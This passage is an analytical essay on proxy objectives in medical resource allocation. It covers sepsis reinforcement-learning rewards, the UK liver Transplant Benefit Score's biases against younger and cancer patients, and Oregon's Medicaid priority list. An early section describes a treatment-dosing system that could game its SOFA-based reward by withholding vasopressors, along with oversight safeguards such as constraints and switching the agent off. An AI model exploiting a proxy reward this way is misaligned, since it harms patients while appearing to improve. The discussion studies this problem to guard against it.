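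Using the SOFA score alone avoids choosing so many weights. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prefers it to a reward based only on the final outcome because clinicians can interpret it and it gives information throughout treatment. But the score's cardiovascular part depends on the vasopressor dose. A patient with low blood pressure scores 1 point without a vasopressor and 3 or 4 on noradrenaline. This makes sense to doctors, since needing the drug is a sign of severe illness, but a system that chooses the dose can improve the score immediately by withholding it. Other organs may later fail and make the score worse, but this discourages withholding the drug only if the system predicts those effects well.

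Rewarding an intermediate sign of health can also distract from the final goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can either stay in an intermediate state that leads to its goal or go on to the goal. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, but the agent must then spend a long time elsewhere. If the stand-in reward includes even a small reward for being in the intermediate state, the policy with the highest average reward stays there. The result does not carry over directly to sepsis, because intensive care patients cannot stay in one state indefinitely. But it is a reason to keep rewards for organ scores small compared with the reward for survival, as the combination above does.

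All these designs have been easier to propose than to test. Researchers judge them mostly on past records or simulated patients. A policy's apparent success then depends on the reward or outcome used to measure it, so a higher score is not yet evidence that the policy would be better for patients.

### Three safeguards

One safeguard is a hard constraint, a limit that the system may not cross however much its goal would gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a strict version in which the agent must keep every uncounted attribute exactly where it is, so any gain in its goal is a real gain. But all 100 of the clinic's hours are in use, so a manager who had to keep follow-up at 60 hours could change nothing. A looser rule of at least 50 hours would lead to the best possible split. With a minimum of 30 hours, the manager would spend 70 on new patients, and true utility would be 13.84, lower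 than at the start. Whoever sets the constraint has to know that follow-up matters and roughly how much.

Constraints are most useful in medicine against dangers that doctors already recognise. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) combines a SOFA reward with explicit safety constraints and cites evidence that mortality rises with lactate. The fixed penalty for breaking guidelines is weaker than a constraint, because a large enough expected benefit can outweigh it. Such a penalty may be right for guidelines, which do not suit every patient, but not for a dose that is never safe.

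Penalties can also fail in unplanned ways. The design with the 10-point penalty divides the total reward by ten and limits the result to between −2 and 2. Ignoring the step-by-step rewards, breaking a guideline lowers the total from 1.5 to 0.5 if the patient survives. If the patient dies, it would lower the total from −1.5 to −2.5, but the limit stops it at −2. The penalty is therefore only half as large for patients who die.

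Another approach is to limit how far the system optimises. The clinic would gain by stopping at 50 hours and lose nothing by stopping anywhere up to 60, but the manager cannot find either point by watching the target. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, a person regularly checks on the agent and replaces its goal or switches it off. They prove that if the agent starts with the attributes that matter most at the margin, and wastes no resources, true utility rises at least at first. Someone who updates the goal often enough, compared with how fast the agent changes the world, can repeat these gains. In the clinic, this means counting new patients up to 50 hours and then stopping, because an hour of follow-up has become just as valuable.

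Without the assumption about waste, the guarantee no longer holds. An agent might destroy a great deal of something its goal leaves out for a tiny gain in the goal, so the only safe choice is to switch it off at once and gain nothing. Combining regular updates with the strict constraint does better in theory. If the person always has the agent trade off the most and least valuable attributes at the margin, and everything else stays fixed, the process reaches the best possible state. But the person must know what each attribute is worth at the margin at every step, and someone who knew that much would have little need to give the agent an incomplete goal.

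A cruder limit seems more practical for sepsis. A hospital could allow only doses that doctors have often given to similar patients. That would rule out the rare treatments with inflated values, but also any rare treatment that was in fact better. It would not help where doctors usually overlook the same thing that the utility function leaves out.

The remaining proposal is to treat the stated goal as evidence about the true one. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) treats reward functions this way and uses clinical notes as further evidence. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) supports the proposal with an argument from economics. Contracts never cover every situation, and people fill the gaps with shared ideas of what is wrong. Designers should likewise expect every reward function to have gaps, however carefully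 they write it.

Suppose the clinic's manager thinks the target is equally likely to be the whole goal or to have left out follow-up by mistake. The expected utility is then √x + 0.5√y, which is highest at 80 hours on new patients and 20 on follow-up. If follow-up does matter, true utility is 13.42, compared with 10 from taking the target literally and 14.07 at the start. The manager's doubt therefore reduces the loss but does not prevent it. A manager who never considered that follow-up might matter would gain nothing from being unsure. Clinical notes can suggest possibilities that the designers missed, but they record what clinicians noticed and valued, which may not include the patient's own priorities.

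All three ideas can be tested on the cost software. Stopping early would not have solved the problem, because the simulated correction raised the Black share at every threshold above the median. Requiring equally sick patients to have similar scores would have worked, but only with a separate measure of sickness. The repair that the researchers and the manufacturer tried was closest to the third idea, since it kept cost as one sign of need and added health as another. It was possible because the insurance claims already contained diagnoses. The new index would still be too low for patients with undiagnosed illnesses.

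## What happened when UK donor livers were allocated by estimated life-years gained?

NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, changed the way it offers donor livers in March 2018. Until then, most livers went to a transplant centre in the donor's region, where doctors chose a patient, mainly by need. The new scheme covers the whole country and ranks patients by how much they are expected to gain. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the scheme's aims as more years of life from transplanted livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. But the ranking formula counts only the next five years, so it uses five-year survival as a proxy for survival over the rest of a patient's life.

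### How the score works

The formula gives each patient a Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) for each liver that becomes available:

TBS = M2 − M1

M2 is the number of days the patient can expect to live over the next five years with that liver, and M1 is the number without a transplant. Neither can exceed about 1,826, the number of days in five years. A patient who can expect to live 1,600 of those days with the liver and 300 without it has a score of 1,300.

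Each figure is the area under a survival curve. If S₂(t) and S₁(t) are the probabilities of being alive at time *t* with and without the transplant, then

TBS = ∫₀⁵ [S₂(t) − S₁(t)] dt

with *t* in years. This is the expected utility rule with a very simple utility function. Every day alive counts as 1 until the end of the fifth year, whatever the patient's health, and every later day counts as 0. The price of the operation drops out because someone will receive the liver in any case. The real cost of giving it to one patient is that the others go on waiting.

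NHS Blood and Transplant's methods paper, *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), describes where the estimates came from. For M1, statisticians used the records of 4,827 adults who joined the waiting list between 2006 and 2012, and for M2, 3,484 transplants from the same years. They fitted separate models for patients with and without liver cancer.

M1 was the harder of the two to estimate, because doctors had generally given livers to the patients who needed them most. Those patients left the waiting-list data when their risk of death was high, so a simple analysis would have made waiting look safer than it was. The statisticians corrected for this by giving extra weight to similar patients who were still waiting, but this left the estimates with wide margins of error.

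The score applies to only some livers and some patients. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), it ranks patients for livers donated after brain-stem death. Even these livers go first to patients in higher tiers, such as people with sudden liver failure, children with a rare liver cancer, and people who need a liver together with a heart, lung or bowel. If nobody in those tiers takes the liver, a random draw sends it nine times in ten to the list ranked by score, which covers adults and larger children with chronic liver disease or hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. One time in ten, it goes to people with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, who are ranked by waiting time. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to a regional centre, where doctors choose the patient.

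NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, counts 6,623 transplants since the scheme began. Leaving out the first months of the pandemic, 2,389 livers went to patients through the list ranked by score, only a little over a third of the total. Within that list, though, the score can determine who gets a given liver, because a centre that receives an offer for a named patient cannot use the liver for anyone else.

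### Why older patients scored higher

In 2024 researchers tested the score on patients whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed between 2002 and 2023. They took 1,808 people who were ill enough to join the waiting list, added representative synthetic data, and worked out what the scheme's models would predict for them. These are the medians, in days:

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
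|---|---|---|
| Without a transplant (M1) | 861 | 263 |
| With a transplant (M2) | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

(The last row gives the median of the individual scores, so it differs slightly from the second row minus the first.)

The older group's score was nearly twice as high as the younger group's. Almost all of the difference came from M1, the predicted survival without a transplant, which was 598 days longer for the younger patients. Predicted survival with a transplant was only 26 days longer for the older patients.

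Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, explain why M2 made so little difference. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so M2 is close to its five-year maximum for nearly everyone. The designers wanted a score that combined need with benefit, but because it counts survival only up to five years, it mostly measures need.

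The model's estimate of need also depends on age. The Edinburgh researchers compared the two age groups on UKELD, a British measure of liver disease severity based on blood tests. Both groups had a median of 56, and their medians also matched on the measures used in the United States and the Eurotransplant countries. A 35-year-old and a 65-year-old with the same blood results could therefore get very different scores, because the model predicted that the older one would die much sooner without a transplant. Some of that difference is surely real, since older people with failing livers tend to be frailer, but it is less clear whether it is threefold. The researchers warn that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may have made the predictions inaccurate.

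Age had a large effect on priority. Some older patients could score high enough to make an offer likely with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very urgent disease. The American and Eurotransplant schemes did not give priority by age.

Narayanan and colleagues quote a liver specialist, Palak Trivedi, who told the Financial Times that people under 45 could never score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The Edinburgh results suggest that some younger patients could score high enough if they became extremely ill. These results are predictions from the scheme's models, so they are strong evidence of how the score ranks people but little evidence of how many of them died.

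### What happens after the fifth year

A patient group had raised the problem in 2015, three years before the scheme began. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the group warned that stopping at five years would understate what younger patients gain. It added that a younger person who dies usually loses more years of life, and that a long wait is especially harmful to someone starting a career or a family. The first two points are about whether the scheme was pursuing its own goal, but even a perfect count of life-years would miss the harm of a long wait.

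The designers said they chose the five-year limit because data for that period "were readily available", while data from longer follow-up were not.

To see how much the limit matters, imagine two patients with the median predictions above, and add some invented assumptions about later years. Suppose 85% of each patient's age group are alive five years after a transplant, and after that 10% of the older survivors and 2% of the younger ones die each year. Suppose also that deaths without a transplant continue at a steady rate, which leaves about 17% of the younger patients and almost none of the older ones alive at five years. The transplant then brings these average gains:

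| Years counted | Gain for the older patient | Gain for the younger patient |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 10 | 7.0 years | 5.6 years |
| 15 | 8.9 years | 9.2 years |
| 20 | 10.1 years | 12.5 years |

The younger patient overtakes the older one only after about 14 years, so doubling the limit to ten years would have left the older patient ahead. At 20 years the younger patient leads by 2.4 years, but discounting future years at 3.5%, as NICE does, would cut that lead to a little under one year.

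So the patient group was probably right about the direction of the error, but a slightly longer follow-up would not have fixed it. The designers would have had to extrapolate well beyond their data to count the later years, and the ranking would have depended on how they extrapolated. Still, leaving those years out values them at zero, which for a 30-year-old is less accurate than almost any reasonable guess.

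### How cancer patients fell down the list

The designers openly chose the five-year limit, but they did not expect the scheme's other main fault, which came from missing data.

By two years after joining the list, the vast majority of patients have had a transplant, died or otherwise left the list. That leaves very few deaths from which to estimate survival in years three to five, especially among cancer patients, but M1 still needs an estimate for those years. The results paper that accompanies the methods paper, also called NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), describes what went wrong. Each model starts from a survival curve for a reference patient, who for cancer was a 57-year-old man with a single 2.6 cm tumour, and adjusts it for other patients. The height of the curve varied greatly with the year in which the reference patient was assumed to have joined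 the list. The scheme used 2009 for cancer and 2006 for other diseases, and treated all new patients as if they had joined in those years.

If the curve for cancer is too high, M1 is too high and the score is too low. Narayanan and colleagues call the result absurd. The models predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. Because the two groups had separate models, this showed up only when someone ran the same patient through both. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) reported the problem in the Lancet in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*.

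NHS Blood and Transplant looked for a way to fix the score by simulating 14 versions of it, using 559 donors and 1,194 patients from the scheme's first full financial year. Cancer patients made up 21% of the list but were first in line for only 5% of the donors in the simulation of the scheme then in force. Across all the versions, that 5% figure ranged from 2% to 24%, depending on which records and reference years the statisticians used. These seemingly technical choices could therefore move cancer patients from almost no access to more than their share of the list.

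| | Deaths, or removals because of worsening illness | Cancer patients first in line | Estimated patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 61 | 12% (of transplants) | – |
| Scheme in force, simulated | 49 | 5% | 4,086 |
| Best version using only registry data | 47 | 18% | 3,826 |
| Version recommended | 48 | 15% | 3,886 |

The working group first rejected the versions that ranked cancer patients first for less than 10% of donors, then those that ranked them first more often than their share of the list. It preferred the remaining version in the third row, but doctors still found one of its survival curves implausible. That version also treated new patients as if they had joined the list in the earliest years on record. The group therefore replaced the curves with ones from outside the registry. For cancer, it used published survival figures for people who might have been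 suitable for a transplant but never had one. For other diseases, it assumed that a patient's illness stayed equally severe for five years and applied published death rates to each day.

The version the group recommended had 200 fewer estimated patient-years than the scheme it was to replace, a fall of about 5%. The statisticians calculated all the totals with the same new estimates of survival on the list, so the error in the old scheme's cancer curve cannot explain its higher total. The newer data on survival after transplant don't explain the difference either, because a version with the new curves but the old transplant data had a slightly lower total than the recommended version, at 3,836. On the group's best estimates, passing over cancer patients gained life-years, at least within five years.

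So the group chose a version that gave cancer patients fairer access, rested on survival curves that doctors could believe, and had about as many deaths as the old one, rather than simply maximising the scheme's stated goal. That seems reasonable, particularly as the 200 patient-years depend on curves borrowed from other studies. But it means that the group was no longer following only the rule "give the liver to whoever gains most". It had added a second aim and judged by eye how much of the first to give up for it.

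The repair also made the age problem worse, because it helped cancer patients, who are older on average than others on the list. Patients aged 60 or over were 33% of the list and received 38% of the livers in practice, but 45% in the simulation of the recommended version. The group acknowledged this but still recommended the version.

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score in October 2022. In May 2023 it stopped using whether a patient was in hospital as a factor in the new model for patients without cancer. In April 2025 patient charities were still asking whether the update had worked as intended for people with cancer.

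There is strong evidence that the score originally ranked cancer patients too low, but it is uncertain how badly this hurt them, and the evidence that it killed people is weak. In the year that the statisticians simulated, 18 of the 256 patients with cancer (7%) died or came off the list because their condition worsened, compared with 5% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Cancer patients also received 12% of the livers in practice, more than the simulation suggested, partly because patients ranked above them do not always take the liver.

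### The case for the scheme

The scheme's developers have defended it with simulations and with results from its first two years. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues compared three ways of ranking patients: by survival on the list alone, by survival after a transplant alone, and by the difference between them, which is the TBS. They tested all three on patients whose records had not been used to build the models, and counted deaths on the list and years of life. The TBS gave the best results. After the scheme began, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, survival from the date of joining the list improved, and survival after transplant did not get worse.

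In 2023 the Lancet also published a reply to the letter on cancer, which made a similar case. According to a reader's comment under Narayanan and colleagues' essay, the reply argued that young people with cancer often have fairly stable livers and that the cancer tends to come back if they have a transplant early, so a low score may sometimes be right. The reply also cited the fall in deaths on the waiting list. The same comment notes that MELD, the severity score the critics preferred, has its own problems with cancer patients.

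The first of these arguments is consistent with the patient-years in the simulations. It suggests that the right share of livers for cancer patients may be lower than their share of the list, which the working group had used as its upper limit. But it doesn't justify the models that predicted longer survival with cancer than without it, because those estimates were wrong even if the ranking they produced was right.

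The simulation results also need caution. When the statisticians simulated the scheme exactly as it then was, they got 49 deaths and removals, but 61 actually occurred. That difference of 12 is larger than the difference between the best and worst of the 14 simulated versions, which had 42 and 52. The simulations missed something, most likely that surgeons turn livers down. In the scheme's first 90 months, one donor's liver led to offers for 18 different named patients, and one patient had 34 offers. If the simulations miss refusals in the same way for every version, they may still rank the versions correctly, but a difference of two or three deaths between versions means very little.

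The longer record is less clear than the first two years. The 90-month review gives the share of patients who died on the list or came off it because their condition worsened. It divides those who joined after March 2018 into yearly groups, and these are the lowest and highest figures:

| | Joined before the scheme | Joined after it began |
|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 10–11% | 6–12% |
| Within two years | 12–14% | 9–14% |

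The best group did much better than anyone before 2018, and the worst did slightly worse within the first year. The worst group probably came later, because Allen and colleagues found a clear fall in the first two years. Survival in the first year after a transplant did not change significantly.

Comparisons of this kind can show whether outcomes changed, but not whether the score caused the change. Livers began to be offered nationally instead of regionally on the same day the score was introduced, and that alone could have saved lives by letting livers go to sicker patients. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this, or a better assessment of need, explains the early improvement. During the pandemic, between March and July 2020, centres could give livers to any urgent patient instead of the one named in the offer, and the following winter four centres temporarily closed to adult transplants.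 Surgeons' use of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped also changed. For eight days in September 2019, an untested software change altered which patients appeared on the ranked list. Because of these other changes, neither the good early years nor the bad later ones are strong evidence about the score.

Comparing age groups over the same years would be more informative, because the pandemic and the move to national offering affected everyone on the list. If waits or deaths rose among younger patients while they fell among older ones, the score would be a likely cause. Part of this evidence exists, since the 90-month review found that the age mix of recipients of livers from brain-dead donors changed significantly. The Edinburgh researchers write that the scheme redirected livers from younger to older patients.

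### Longer waits and deaths

It does not follow that younger patients died because of this. The Edinburgh researchers describe death rates on the list as having evened out across ages after 2018. Among the patients in the 2021 simulations, about 3% of those under 50 died or came off the list because they got worse, compared with about 7% of those aged 60 or over. These findings do not agree very well, but neither suggests that younger patients were dying more often than older ones. Some younger patients may still have died who would have lived under the old system. Checking this would require death rates by age from before and after the change, adjusted for how ill the patients were.

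The evidence about waiting is more direct, though much of it comes from patients and the charities that represent them. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations, accepts that fewer people died waiting but says some groups wait much longer than others. PSC is primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in people's twenties or thirties. The review includes accounts from people who had transplants at 27, 39 and 41. One had waited more than three years and by the second year could do little but sleep on the sofa. Another had planned how to end their own life if things got worse.

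These accounts show how bad a long wait can be, but not how common long waits are, because people with bad experiences have more reason to write in. In the 2018–19 simulation data, half of the 111 patients with PSC received a liver from the donors in the study, slightly more than the 47% for the whole list, and only one died or came off the list because of worsening illness. Some of the other half may have waited a very long time, and waits may have grown since, but the data are consistent with time spent ill being the main harm to this group.

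The score leaves out that harm because it counts a day spent exhausted on the list the same as a day of good health after a transplant. This too works against younger patients, who spend more days waiting. Suppose life on the list has a weight of 0.5 and life after a transplant 0.8. Using the Edinburgh medians, the older patient gains 0.8 × 1,599 − 0.5 × 263, or about 1,148 quality-adjusted days, and the younger one gains 0.8 × 1,573 − 0.5 × 861, or about 828. The older patient's score is then about 1.4 times the younger one's instead of nearly twice. Adding quality of life would therefore narrow the gap but not close it, at least while the count still stops at five years.

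### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant set up a formal review of the scheme, with input from patients and the public as well as doctors and nurses. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, told patients to expect a final report by summer 2025. The timetable slipped a little, and according to PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025), charities and patients received the draft recommendations at two online meetings on 23 September.

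The charity's response six days later, PSC Support's *NLOS*, describes the main ones:

- The scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable.
- A score based on need should include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD, since the risk of death alone does not capture need.
- Patients should be able to appeal against their priority, and the charity wants this to start immediately.
- The score should be simpler and easier to update, with a calculator that patients and doctors can use.

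The review also proposed bringing cancer and the variant syndromes into a single system, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses. The points would reflect an open judgement about how much priority each group should get, replacing the survival estimates that caused the trouble.

M2 had little effect on the ranking, so basing the score on need would probably change less than the recommendation on age. Narayanan and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with the age effect: collect better long-term data, limit how far recipients' ages may depart from what society thinks fair, or stop using age. They like the last one least, though they admit it may be the easiest to defend to the public. If the score ignored age, a 35-year-old and a 65-year-old with the same test results would rank closer together. But the patient group argued in 2015 that the younger one usually has more years to gain,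 and a scheme that maximised life-years over a long enough period would put that patient first. People can reasonably prefer to treat the two equally, but that is a different goal from maximising life-years.

Measuring quality of life will be harder. The review and PSC Support both note a lack of validated tools for comparing it across patients with different liver diseases. Once such a measure affects who gets a liver, patients and their doctors will have a reason to report the worst symptoms they honestly can.

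An appeal could help someone whose situation the formula misses. At present, doctors have the most freedom to help such patients with livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, because centres choose who receives them. PSC Support calls these livers a lifeline for some of its members and wants centres to keep that choice until a new scheme has proved fair. It also worries about delay. The draft review reported that NHS Blood and Transplant had not made some changes to the present scheme more than five years after agreeing to them.

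The allocation policy that took effect on 3 October 2025 still ranked patients by the Transplant Benefit Score. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished its review and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work to implement it. Rowe sat on the working group that revised the score in 2021, and in 2023 he co-wrote the Lancet letter that called its output implausible. It is unclear how far the changes have progressed since December.

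## What happened when Oregon ranked treatments by cost and estimated benefit?

The UK liver scheme ranks patients for a single treatment and takes no account of cost. In 1990 the state of Oregon tried something much broader. It ranked almost every medical treatment by its cost per unit of estimated benefit, intending to use the list to decide what its Medicaid programme would cover. (Medicaid is public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, which the federal and state governments fund jointly.)

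In 1987 Oregon's legislature stopped paying for most organ transplants to spend more on care during pregnancy. That December a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia, Coby Howard, died after Medicaid had refused to pay for a bone marrow transplant. *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services* (Perry and Hotze, 2011) describes the debate that followed, in which John Kitzhaber, a state senator and former emergency doctor, argued that thousands of poor Oregonians lacked even basic care. A 1989 law promised Medicaid to every legal resident below the federal poverty line. The Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991) put the number of newly eligible people at about 118,200.

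To afford this, the state would cover fewer treatments. A commission of five doctors, a public health nurse, a social worker and four consumers would rank treatments from most to least important. The legislature would fund them in that order until the money ran out, and Medicaid would not cover the rest. When money was short, the state would drop the lowest-ranked treatments still covered instead of removing people from the programme.

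According to the standard theory Hadorn describes, ranking treatments by cost per unit of benefit produces the most health from a fixed budget. The ratio at the funding line works like NICE's threshold, except that the budget determines it.

### The formula and what went into it

The Commission's first formula was

C / (NB × D)

where C is the cost of a treatment, NB is its net benefit (the expected improvement in quality of life on a scale from 0 to 1) and D is how many years the benefit lasts. NB × D is a number of QALYs, so the result is a cost per QALY, and the treatments with the lowest results went to the top. Oregon did not discount future years.

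Fifty volunteer groups of clinicians estimated the chances that a typical patient would be well, ill in some particular way or dead after five years, with and without treatment. The values for each kind of illness came from a telephone survey. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* reports that interviewers made about 4,500 calls in early 1990 to complete 1,001 interviews. Interviewers asked people to imagine living permanently with each of 23 symptoms and several physical and social limitations, and to rate each from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health).

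Some of the averages are hard to believe. Vomiting, diarrhoea or stomach aches reduced quality of life by 0.370, almost as much as a bad burn over large areas of the body (0.372). More than a third of the responses were inconsistent.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of the US Congress, worked through an example in its 1992 evaluation of the plan, which Terdal (2024), in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, later submitted to Oregon's legislature. It concerns surgery for chronic inflammation of the middle ear:

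| State after five years | Quality of life | Chance without surgery | Chance with surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect health | 1 | 50% | 91% |
| Ear pain or trouble hearing | 0.783 | 10% | 3% |
| Trouble learning or thinking, and limited recreation | 0.571 | 25% | 5% |
| Dead | 0 | 15% | 1% |

Expected quality of life is 0.721 without surgery and 0.962 with it, so the net benefit is 0.241. Over 69 years, that adds up to 16.6 QALYs. The surgery costs $1,500, or about $90 per QALY.

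A 15% death rate within five years looks very high for an ear condition. If only 1% of untreated children died and the other 14% were in perfect health, the net benefit would be 0.101 and the cost per QALY about $215. The formula gave $122 for removing an inflamed appendix, so which of the two operations ranks higher depends on this one estimate.

### The draft of May 1990

The Commission released a draft list in May 1990, and it quickly became notorious. Surgery for appendicitis and surgery for ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding, both ranked close to capping a tooth with exposed pulp. DiPrete and Coffman recall in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that correcting teeth displaced by thumb-sucking ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions.

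Baker (1999), in *Cost-Effectiveness Articles*, summarises an analysis by the physician David Eddy, who pointed out that the choice was between one operation for ectopic pregnancy and 105 tooth caps. The figures below are invented, apart from that ratio, but they show how the two treatments could come out level:

| | Net benefit | Years | QALYs | Cost | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth cap | 0.10 | 4 | 0.4 | $50 | $125 |
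| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | 0.84 | 50 | 42 | $5,250 | $125 |

The operation does 105 times as much good as a cap and costs 105 times as much, so the two rank together. Spending $5,250 on either one produces 42 QALYs, which go to one woman or are spread among 105 people with damaged teeth. The ranking therefore doesn't imply that a tooth matters as much as a woman's life. Whether the two results are equally good is a question about fairness between people. The state would have had to choose between them only if the funding line fell nearby.

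DiPrete and Coffman, who worked on the plan, write that the draft list conflicted with the judgement of every commissioner, whether doctor or lay member. The Commission abandoned it without sending it to the legislature, so it never governed anyone's care, and there is no evidence that it harmed a patient.

### Was the method at fault, or the data?

David Hadorn, whom the Commission lists among its expert advisers, argued in 1991 that better data would not have fixed the list. He said cost-effectiveness analysis leaves out the "rule of rescue", people's strong urge to save someone whose life is in danger, whatever the cost, and so ranks expensive life-saving treatments lower than people can accept.

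Eddy's analysis, published the same year, put more weight on how Oregon had applied the method. The Commission had grouped together patients who differed too much, and had made mistakes about outcomes and how long they lasted. Some critics had also considered each treatment's benefit but forgotten its cost. Eddy didn't think a surprising result was enough to condemn Oregon's analysis, since there would be little point in doing one if everybody already knew the right order.

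However, he took the rule of rescue seriously. People may be glad when others get life-saving care, which Baker calls an external value and Eddy called "vicarious utility". If so, Oregon's utility function was incomplete, and a better survey could measure what it left out.

One way to do this is the person trade-off, in which people judge how many lives saved would be as good as curing 100 people of a condition. Suppose someone places a condition halfway between death and normal health, a utility of 0.5. By that measure, curing 100 people is as good as saving 50 lives. But if the same person says that curing 100 people is only as good as saving 25 lives, then 100 × (1 − u) = 25, so the condition's utility, u, is 0.75 and the cure is worth half as much relative to saving lives. Baker doubts that the public could answer Eddy's questions any more easily than the original ones.

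Baron and Ubel (2001), in *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, tested a different explanation, that people choosing between options tend to concentrate on the feature that seems most important. In an earlier study, most people preferred a road safety programme that saved 100 lives for $55 million to one that saved 30 for $12 million. Yet when asked how many lives the expensive programme would have to save to be as attractive as the cheaper one, people usually gave a number above 100. They considered cost when giving a number but mostly ignored it when choosing.

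In Baron and Ubel's first experiment, 70 people recruited online rated how much good each of 16 treatments did, from none to as much as preventing a death. They rated each treatment once without its cost, and again at a low, a medium and a high cost. The researchers then showed them a list based on their medium-cost ratings and asked which treatments ranked too high or too low. Twenty-three people left the list unchanged. The other 47 tended to move up the more expensive treatments (an average correlation of 0.11) and, to a similar degree, those with the larger benefit (0.10).

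These correlations are statistically significant but small. The list was also quite unlike Oregon's, because cost hardly affected the ratings used to make it. Multiplying a treatment's cost by ten lowered its rating by about 2.5 points out of 100, but would multiply its cost per QALY by ten in Oregon's formula. The experiment is good evidence that people may reject a ranking built from their own answers, but it can't show how much of the reaction in Oregon this explains. It also doesn't show whether the ratings or the revisions were closer to what people really valued.

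A second problem is that people exaggerate minor complaints when they use rating scales. When Ubel and colleagues described a pea-sized cyst on the hand that hurt about once a month, people rated life with it at 92 out of 100 on average. If that rating is taken literally, curing 13 such cysts would do more good than saving a life. In another experiment, Baron and Ubel asked some people, before they gave their ratings, whether a treatment did more or less than half as much good as preventing a death. These people were less inclined to revise the list.

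Such exaggeration could have produced Oregon's oddest results without any rule of rescue. If the true benefit of the tooth cap in the table were 0.02 instead of 0.10, its cost per QALY would be $625 and it would rank far below the operation. So Eddy was probably right that the draft was a poor test of the method. Hadorn may still have been right that people would dislike an accurate list, but the 1990 draft couldn't show whether he was.

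### Ranked categories and adjustment by hand

The Commission replaced the formula with a three-stage method. It first sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories, drawing on public meetings. The top category contained treatments that prevent death from an acute condition and lead to full recovery, such as removing an inflamed appendix. The bottom category contained treatments that make little or no difference to quality of life. Within each category, the Commission ranked treatments by net benefit, without dividing by cost. Finally, the commissioners went through the list line by line and moved whatever seemed out of place.

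The new list, from May 1991, had 709 lines, and the legislature decided to fund the first 587. Staff thought the final review had moved about a quarter of the lines. The OTA found that 53% had moved at least 25 places and 24% at least 100. Sixty treatments crossed the funding cutoff, half in each direction. Estimated net benefit had surprisingly little effect on the final ranking, and cost was not a major influence either.

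The categories solved the problem of the tooth caps by including a version of the rule of rescue. But they introduced a new source of error, because a recurring illness could reasonably count as either acute or chronic, and the choice could greatly change its rank. Each line on the list was also broad, so patients who would do very well with a treatment could miss out because it ranked low for the average patient, while others with a poor outlook received their treatments.

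### The federal rejection

Oregon needed federal permission to run Medicaid this way. On 3 August 1992 the US health secretary, Louis Sullivan, refused it, saying the plan would violate the new Americans with Disabilities Act. His department concluded that the list was based in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than another person's. The department objected mainly to the telephone survey, in which people without a disability had rated life with one.

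Oregon had dropped the formula by then, but the survey still affected net benefit within the categories. Oregon's own analysis showed that replacing the survey's values with a constant 0.5 would move more than 120 treatments, about one in six, by at least 30 places, and one of them by 161. So the survey clearly mattered, though the categories and the adjustments by hand mattered more. The department also objected to particular lines. For example, the plan covered liver transplants for cirrhosis unless alcohol had caused it, and Oregon had given no medical reason for the difference.

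Oregon removed the survey data, and the Clinton administration approved a revised plan in 1993. DiPrete and Coffman write that the commissioners did not think their method had been biased, and that the commissioners then relied more on their own judgement because they could no longer use most measures of outcome. That made prejudice harder to detect, but not necessarily less common. Robert Kaplan, who had developed the quality-of-life scale that Oregon adapted, was angry because leaving quality of life out of the calculation would give less weight to treatments that improved a disabled person's condition without curing it or saving their life.

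### The list since 1993

A new method took effect in 2008. The Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013) describes nine categories with weights from 1 to 100. A treatment's score is its category's weight multiplied by the condition's impact, the treatment's effectiveness and how often patients need it. Treatment for schizophrenia scores 75 × 16 × 3 × 1 = 3,600, while treatment for a mild sprain scores 5 × 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 2. Cost only breaks ties. The commissioners adjusted fewer than 5% of the lines by hand, compared with over 70% under the previous method.

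The weights are still value judgements, but unlike those of 1991, they don't favour treating fatal conditions. Maternity care has a weight of 100, prevention 95 and contraception 70, while treating or curing a fatal condition has only 40. An appendectomy, once in the top category, is now in the sixth, though it can still rank high if its other scores are high.

The list has saved less money than its designers hoped. In 2007 DiPrete and Coffman reported an estimate that covering the funded treatments cost about 90% as much as covering the whole list would have, partly because many expensive treatments rank high. The federal government had also been reluctant to let Oregon fund fewer treatments when money was short, so the state had cut eligibility and payments instead, which the plan was meant to avoid.

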